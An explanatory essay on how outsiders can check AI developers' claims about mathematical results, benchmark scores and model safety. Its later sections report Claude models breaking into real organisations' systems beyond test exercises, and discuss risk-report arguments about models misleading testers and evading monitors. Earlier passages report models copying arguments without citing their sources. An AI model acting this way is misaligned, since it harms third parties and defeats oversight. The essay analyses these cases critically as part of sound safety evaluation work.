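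The second batch also dealt with where the ideas came from. Each contributor wrote down in advance what was new in their proof and how hard they thought the problem was. Richard Schwartz had contributed a variant of a theorem he had published about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He predicted that an AI would have to either invent its own proof or find his paper and translate the argument, and said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his argument. One followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same letters as labels, but never cited it. Because the referees knew the literature, they could recognise the source without seeing any training data.

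All three solutions still passed, because referees could not fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad citations. In October the referees scored attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains. They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

First Proof's later rounds are strong evidence of what public models can do without help, because the organisers controlled the conditions. But the largest announcements have come from unreleased models that the organisers have never run.

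### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved or made progress on ten open problems. The company published a paper of nearly 250 pages, Lean proofs and a document in which the model reconstructed how it had found each result. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or say how many other problems it had tried. The cost is also unclear, because Willison understood it to be under $2,000 per problem, whereas Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* gives $2,000 as the total.

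One result concerned groups, the systems of symmetries that also appear in the classification theorem. A group is *sofic* if rearrangements of finite sets of points can imitate it as closely as anyone likes. More exactly, for any finite collection of elements from the group and any error $\varepsilon>0$, we can assign each element a rearrangement of the same finite set of points so that two conditions hold. Products come out right at all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points, and any two different elements send all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points to different places. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's paper proved that at least one is not.

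OpenAI said in its press release that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But the key step in the soficity proof combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that these papers showed mathematicians had not been stuck. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in their paper, and blamed the exaggeration on the company's "big PR machine". Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

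Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious accusation about another of the ten results, on packing balls in spaces of many dimensions. He said the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his and presented it as new. He called this deliberate and said it pointed to research misconduct. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company corrected the press release and promised small updates to the paper.

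Anyone can check what the earlier papers contained by comparing the publications. On soficity, the critics were right about the press release, and OpenAI in effect conceded this by changing it. The evidence that OpenAI acted deliberately is much weaker. First Proof's referees had found in June that models often leave out the sources of their arguments without being asked to, so carelessness could explain a missing citation. Carelessness wouldn't excuse the omission, though, because people at OpenAI decided what to publish.

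A transcript of the model's work would show whether it had opened the 2016 and 2019 papers. Even if it reached the same ideas without opening them, it might have learned those ideas in training. If specialists in each field had searched the literature before the announcement, they would probably have prevented most of the dispute.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Shortly before midnight on 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted several results he had obtained with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The most important was that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The next day OpenAI announced a proof of the same kind of breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction and are the subject of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes.

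Both teams relied on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The official prize problem allows an outside force. Most specialists had ignored it, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might be enough to make the equations fail. Quanta Magazine reported that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. Their papers show that the basic strategy was theirs, but Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI also benefited from unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge.

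OpenAI concedes part of this. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Such a rumour is useful even without details, because it suggests which problems are worth a great deal of computing.

OpenAI says it first set its agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. When they solved a version of the Euler problem that involves no outside force, the company moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and reached a proof 88 hours after the effort began. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens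 and that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". People also steered the search by showing the agents the Euler solution and using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the outside force only after it heard about his work with Alpöge, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The two had used Codex throughout their project and thought their prompts were private. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether the company's model had seen those prompts. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck said no but would not say whether the company had trained the model on user data.

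OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck told reporters, as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. But OpenAI also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. These statements are compatible because the data could have been used in training without any person or agent looking up the pair's work.

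The choice of method is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. The official problem has four versions, and the two that require a breakdown allow an outside force. OpenAI says it gave the proof and disproof versions to separate groups of agents, and that the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If so, the rumour is enough to explain the timing, and the published papers the method. OpenAI could have found its proof without the pair's work, but outsiders have only the company's word that it did.

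The two sides also disagree about what they said to each other on 6 September. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result as sole author, in a paper acknowledging that its model had solved the problem. He also alleges that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He says that when he threatened to go to the media, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work. He says he got in touch to coordinate the two releases, was surprised to learn that the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes, and then discussed various options with Buckmaster. Bubeck apologised for one remark. The Next Web had not verified either account when it published *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Even if Buckmaster's account of the calls is accurate,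 it is evidence only of how OpenAI dealt with credit and doesn't show how its model found the proof.

### Records that would have helped

Different records would have settled each of these disputes:

| Case | Open question | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2025 | Did people help, and how many attempts did each model make? | Complete logs of a run supervised by the organisers |
| First Proof, February 2026 | How much did OpenAI's experts contribute? | The actual transcripts, with every attempt and the reason for choosing one |
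| Ten results, August 2026 | Did the model use the earlier papers, and how often did it fail? | Full transcripts, a dated literature search and a list of all problems tried |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Did OpenAI use the pair's unpublished work? | Time-stamped prompts, the pair's deposited drafts and logs of access to user data |
| Calls of 6 September 2026 | Who proposed what? | A recording, or notes that both sides had approved |

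OpenAI has since disclosed one of the missing numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried, but that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Time-stamps are most useful when someone else holds them, since a company could edit its own logs. Without revealing a file's contents, the company can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing the file changes the hash, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is unchanged. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published hashes of their drafts in August, and OpenAI could have published hashes of its prompts each day. Comparing the two sets of files would then show what the pair already had on 1 September, and whether OpenAI's prompts had mentioned an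 outside force from the start.

That comparison couldn't rule out a hint that someone passed on in conversation. To check OpenAI's statement that nobody searched user data, an outside reviewer would need to examine the records of who had opened the pair's Codex sessions.

The effect of training would be hardest to establish. Finding the pair's drafts in the training data wouldn't show that the model needed them. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model without them, which would be extremely expensive. Keeping unpublished work out of the training data is much easier. First Proof's contributors tested their questions for the second batch only on services that promised not to retain them. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the strongest models available, because it didn't offer that option.

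## Checking claims about a model's performance

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published its own results the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%, and both are correct.

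The two runs used different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, gives it tools and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long sessions. Scores also varied with how much reasoning ARC Prize told the model to do:

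| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning made the standard runs cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% on that harness is the fair comparison, and it is still eight times Sol's score.

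### What has to be fixed

Anyone who wants to reproduce a score therefore needs to know the harness, the tools, and how much computing power the model could use. They also need the exact version, because one name can cover several. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI test at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3-medium, one of the versions OpenAI later released, scored 53% on the same test. Someone who tested that version could not have reproduced the preview's score. Developers also update models without renaming them, and Mossel points out that even the team that ran an experiment may then be unable to repeat it.

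The number of attempts allowed per question can affect a score as much as the choice of model. A model with an even chance of solving each question scores 50% with one attempt. If a question counts as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds, the same model scores about 94% ($1-0.5^4$).

A model's score also depends on how its answers are graded. According to Our World in Data, models tested on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, submit their answers as Python code and get one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. A grader who read the reasoning might give some credit for a good argument with a slip at the end, and none for a lucky guess.

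Outsiders find it hardest to establish who has seen a test's questions. A model trained on them may have memorized the answers. One check is to change the names and numbers in a question and see whether the model still gets it right. Developers can also use the questions to raise a model's score without training on them, by testing each experimental version and keeping the changes that improve the result. A dispute about FrontierMath centred on this possibility.

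### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems for it, under confidentiality agreements and with instructions not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, posted the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

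The following month, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known whom they were working for. Epoch AI then described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would hold back. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them.

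Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the discussion under the post and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that even a written agreement would help much, since compliance would be hard to check. Others were less worried about training than about OpenAI using the problems to compare experimental models. OpenAI staff denied having used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% score was genuine, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-back problems, which it was still preparing.

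When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power to get its 25%, and that the two tests had used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also tested an earlier version of the model. Both scores could therefore be right, but outsiders couldn't check because they couldn't run the December version.

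Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they began work, and to publish such arrangements from the start. Holding back the solutions to 50 problems was an improvement, but OpenAI still received the problem statements, and a company can hire mathematicians to solve problems it has seen. A *held-out test*, one whose questions the developer hasn't seen, gives better protection.

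FrontierMath's hardest tier, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, is now nearly useless for comparing the best models. The top score was about 5% at first. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's models have since solved problems whose answers nobody knew, so leaked answers can't be the main explanation for their mathematical ability, though this doesn't settle whether early access helped o3 in 2024. Epoch AI's newer benchmark of Erdős problems largely avoids the problem of early access to answers. All of its problems were still open in August 2026, according to Burnham in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, so no sponsor could own an answer key.

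### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also get a misleading score on questions it has never seen, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

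Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. Meta got this rating with an "experimental chat version" that it had tuned to appeal to voters and did not release. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version of Maverick came 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

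Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the months before the launch. LMArena let some companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Suppose that all 27 variants were equally good. Each one's measured score would equal the true level plus some random error, because a limited number of visitors voted on it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$, the expected best score is

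$$\text{true level}+2.0\,\sigma .$$

A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors above its true level. But with 27 of them, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.977^{27}$, or about 47%. On a test of 400 questions, a model that truly gets half of them right has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A company that tried 27 such models could therefore expect to report about 55% without having improved anything. (The gain would be smaller if every variant answered the same 400 questions, because a lucky set of questions helps them all.)

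Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta's competitor Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of a model to the site under different names, and the ratings differed by 17 points. LMArena correctly objected that real variants are not equally good, so a company that picks the highest scorer is partly picking the best model. If the variants' true abilities vary as widely as the random errors do, the winner's expected score is about $2.8\sigma$ above the average ability, and half of that gap comes from greater ability. The other half is luck and will disappear on a new test.

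LMArena also pointed out that a released model keeps collecting votes, which gradually corrects its rating. That works well for a website with a constant supply of new voters, but it doesn't help with a benchmark score that a company measures once and announces. More votes wouldn't have corrected Maverick's rating either, because the rated model wasn't the one people could download. A reader needs to know how many variants the company tried and how the released version scores on a fresh test.

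### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber could reply that their detectors weren't good enough. To know which detectors were good, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, which was the question in dispute. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the people involved, called this circle the *experimenter's regress* in his book *Changing Order* (1985).

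By the mid-1970s, nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. They calibrated detectors by feeding in artificial pulses, and other groups' equipment picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape. His critics also found that he had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another laboratory's when, because of a time-zone mix-up, the recordings were more than four hours apart. Collins argued that none of this logically forced physicists to reject Weber's claim, and that social pressures helped to end the dispute. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had weighed the evidence and had good reasons. Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about this episode, though the reasons were good only when taken together.

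A similar circle arises when an outsider fails to reproduce a model's score. The developer can blame poor elicitation, such as bad prompts or too little computing time, and is often right. If ARC Prize had only had its standard harness, it would have measured 62.7% and might have wrongly doubted the score of 99.9%. But if the only accepted sign of good elicitation is a score of 99.9%, no failure to reproduce the score can count against the claim.

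ARC Prize escaped this problem because it could run the model with OpenAI's method and get the higher score itself. When the two sides cooperate less, it can help for the outsider to calibrate by first using the same setup to reproduce a result that both accept. The developer can still say that the disputed task is different, as Weber did, but can no longer say that the outsider doesn't know how to run the model. A tester can also question the developer beforehand. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities were not misleading. However, the answers came from OpenAI, so their reliability depends on the company's.

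### AlphaChip

The longest dispute of this kind in AI concerns a method that Google now calls AlphaChip. A computer chip contains large blocks of memory and other components, called macros, and engineers must decide where to put them before they arrange the millions of smaller parts. In June 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a new way to do this in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, in the journal *Nature*. A neural network places the macros one at a time. When it has finished, it receives a reward

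$$R=-\text{wirelength}-\lambda\,\text{congestion}-\gamma\,\text{density},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much crowded wiring and crowded parts count against it. The network first practises on a collection of older designs, which is the *pre-training*, and then on the new one. Google's researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and that Google had used the method for its own AI chips. Those designs were confidential, so no outsider could repeat the main comparison.

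The first serious challenge came from inside Google, where a study led by Satrajit Chatterjee found that simulated annealing did at least as well as Google's method. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Google, which said the study had not met its standards, declined to let the group publish it. The company dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued.

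The most thorough outside test was *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. Andrew Kahng had refereed the *Nature* paper and written a favourable commentary on it. The group used Google's published code, reconstructed some missing parts, and ran all the methods on public chip designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial program from Cadence mostly beat Google's method. Kahng later retracted his commentary. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, reviewed the evidence and argued that the *Nature* paper's claims did not hold up.

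Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the San Diego group had tested a weakened version of their method. They said the group had not pre-trained the network, had gathered practice data with 26 processes instead of 512, and had used 8 graphics processors instead of 16. They also said the group had stopped training too early and had tested on older kinds of chip.

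The objection that the critics didn't pre-train the network is strong, because learning from earlier designs was the main idea of the *Nature* paper. But Google didn't release a pre-trained network until September 2024, and the chip designs used to train it are still secret. Google's researchers say that anyone could have used the public code to pre-train the network on other designs. That is partly fair, but if the result had been poor, Google could have blamed the choice of designs. Google's own instructions for the public code had also included results from a network trained from scratch, so it was reasonable for the critics to test it that way.

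*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it had removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method. In 2025 the San Diego group published an updated assessment that included pre-training and more modern designs, and the group still did not find that Google's method beat the best conventional ones.

Google's other evidence is that its engineers kept using AlphaChip for several generations of chips, and that the chipmaker MediaTek adopted it too. Companies that spend huge sums on manufacturing a chip have a strong reason to avoid bad layouts, so their continued use of the method is good evidence that it works well enough for real products. It is much weaker evidence for the claim the critics dispute, that the method beats simulated annealing given the same amount of computation, because nobody outside Google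 can see what the engineers compared it with.

The paper therefore remains published, Google continues to defend it, and the critics have not withdrawn their objections. The claim that AlphaChip produces usable layouts is well supported, but no one has confirmed that it beats the best older methods on designs that outsiders can inspect. To make progress, the two sides would have to agree first on a set of public designs and a computing budget, then each run their own method.

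### A record that outsiders could recompute

Outsiders can check more when a developer publishes its measurements as well as its conclusion. For example, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November 2026, gives the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

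Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Doing the same for every token in a text gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, and the loss is

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

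METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 published values. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

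Anyone with the 13 numbers can repeat this and dispute it, and people did so within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern about how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the early progress would look slower than it was and the later acceleration would look larger. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text was small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result.

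gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the numbers but objects to expecting the trend to continue. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then, around March 2026, released a model that combined two years of accumulated research. On this view, the steep line shows a company catching up. This seems at least as plausible as a lasting change of pace, since the steep part covers only about nine months. Outsiders can debate the question without access to OpenAI's computers, and a few more models should help settle it.

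Outsiders can recompute the sevenfold figure from the 13 loss values, but they can't recompute the values themselves, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code using raw models that it doesn't release. Pachocki concedes that publishing the values helps competitors, which is some reason to believe them. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer released that company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows the loss falling. The two companies' values aren't directly comparable, because differences in tokens and test text change the result.

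Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from something other than lower loss.

### Independent testing on hidden questions

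ARC Prize has one of the better schemes in use for testing companies' models. It publishes some tasks for practice and keeps the rest hidden, and it counts a score as verified only if it came from the hidden tasks through its own official process. An academic panel has reviewed the method. Verified results go on a public leaderboard. For Astra, ARC Prize published the cost and harness as well as the score, so readers could learn that 99.9% and 7.8% came from different setups.

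The weak point is that commercial models run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the hidden tasks to a company to test its model. ARC Prize requires every company to agree not to retain the tasks, but it cannot inspect the company's servers to check that they have been deleted. It acknowledges that some risk remains and therefore calls these tasks "semi-private".

A second hidden set of tasks never goes to the companies. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones. ARC Prize uses the private set for an annual competition in which entrants submit their whole system to be run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. All the winning systems are open source, so anyone can run them again. The competition's results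 are much stronger evidence than a commercial model's verified score, but leading companies don't enter their best models because they would have to give them away.

Verified scores have also become harder to interpret as developers supply more of the software. ARC Prize can confirm that Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but it can't read the reasoning that the adapter carries from one request to the next. It can examine only the moves in each ARC-AGI-3 game and whether the game was won or lost. First Proof also ran the AI systems itself, but specialists could read the finished proofs.

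## Checking claims that a model is safe

A claim that a model is safe covers uses that nobody has tried yet, but the only evidence for it is a list of cases in which nothing went wrong, rather than a proof.

Mathematicians have learned not to rely on such lists. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every whole number $n \ge 2$, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count, so $12=2\cdot2\cdot3$ has three.) The conjecture first fails at $n = 906{,}150{,}257$.

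### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and a tester tries $n$ of those uses, chosen independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record makes $p$ look implausible, so the largest plausible failure rate solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. After 3,000 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses. That still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

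Rare failures are easy to miss in practice too. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs in all, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had about an 88% chance of including none of the six.

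The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the uses the claim covers, which is rarely true of tests. A set of 3,000 runs might be 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, which would reveal little about how the model responds to a 31st. Real users also create situations the testers didn't think of, and some users try to make the model misbehave. Tests can also overstate the risk, since testers often look for failures and so create situations much harder than ordinary use.

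Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The rate in Anthropic's July review was one in 23,500, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different mixtures of models and exercises. Neither is a good estimate of how often Claude would break into something while working for an ordinary customer, because ordinary customers aren't asking for a cyberattack and their version has safeguards that these tests left out.

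### Safety cases

Engineers face the same problem with machines that fail rarely but disastrously. In several industries they write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on narrower claims, each backed by evidence such as test results or design features. A critic can then object to a particular step, much as Katz did with Wiles's proof.

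A safety case can also be an empty formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

Anthropic has published documents that resemble safety cases since 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the first that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic meant the assessment to also cover future models within a specified scope.

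An objection to a safety case can concern its evidence, its inference or its scope. METR (2026) objected to both evidence and inference in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that, even if the survey had been perfect, Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research but had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up that research before it could do all of it.

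METR still agreed with the conclusion, though it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. By May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The lack of such reports was evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release it.

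A safety claim can be true as worded and still cover less than readers assume. A claim that a model poses a low risk of *catastrophe* could be true even if the model broke into several companies. The claim also does not cover a more capable model released the following month.

Developers sometimes find weaknesses in their own safety evidence. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company retroactively raised its rating of some chemical and biological risks after it discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. In its earlier rating, Anthropic had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

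### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

One section of the 186-page August report concerns *misalignment*, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, or pursues the right aims in ways its developer wouldn't accept. Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". The rating applies to the models it had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall.

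Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which they would need in order to do serious harm unnoticed. The next three are about misalignment. Anthropic expects little harm from the kinds it already knows about. It thinks the models are very unlikely to have a severe problem that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed, and it expects little harm from severe problems that appear only in certain contexts.

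Two further claims are about safeguards, such as monitoring and sandboxing. Anthropic thinks these would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but it is less sure about unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not an independent check.

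For a catastrophe of this kind, then, a model would have to be capable of causing one, act on misaligned aims, and get past the safeguards. If each of these had a 10% chance and they were independent, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. But they probably aren't independent, because a model capable of causing a catastrophe is also likely to be better at passing alignment tests and evading monitors. If the other two chances rise to 50% for such a model, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

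Anthropic's case against a hidden, pervasive problem has a similar weakness. It draws on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic rates such a problem as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each source alone, but "very unlikely" based on all four. Combining them this way is reasonable if the four would fail for different reasons. But if a model could mislead its testers, the alignment tests would be wrong, and some of the conclusions drawn from earlier models might be wrong too.

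In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report using a broader range of evidence, including its own measurements of the model. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to the wording and an improvement to the method, but did not change any of its conclusions.

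The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement less reassuring than it sounds, because AI companies spend most of their effort on making models more capable. A model with good aims might stay safe as it improves, but each improvement weakens the case that a model is safe because it can't do much damage. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

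Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their objection would stand even if every statement in the report were true, because the report is weak evidence that Anthropic's models are safe if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model.

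The reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version of the report. Someone who read only that version could not have known this, and might have assumed, as people often do, that the withheld evidence supported the company's claims.

METR's verdict is a best guess by informed outsiders with limited evidence. It gives some support to the "low" rating for July's models, but much less to Anthropic's reasons for it.

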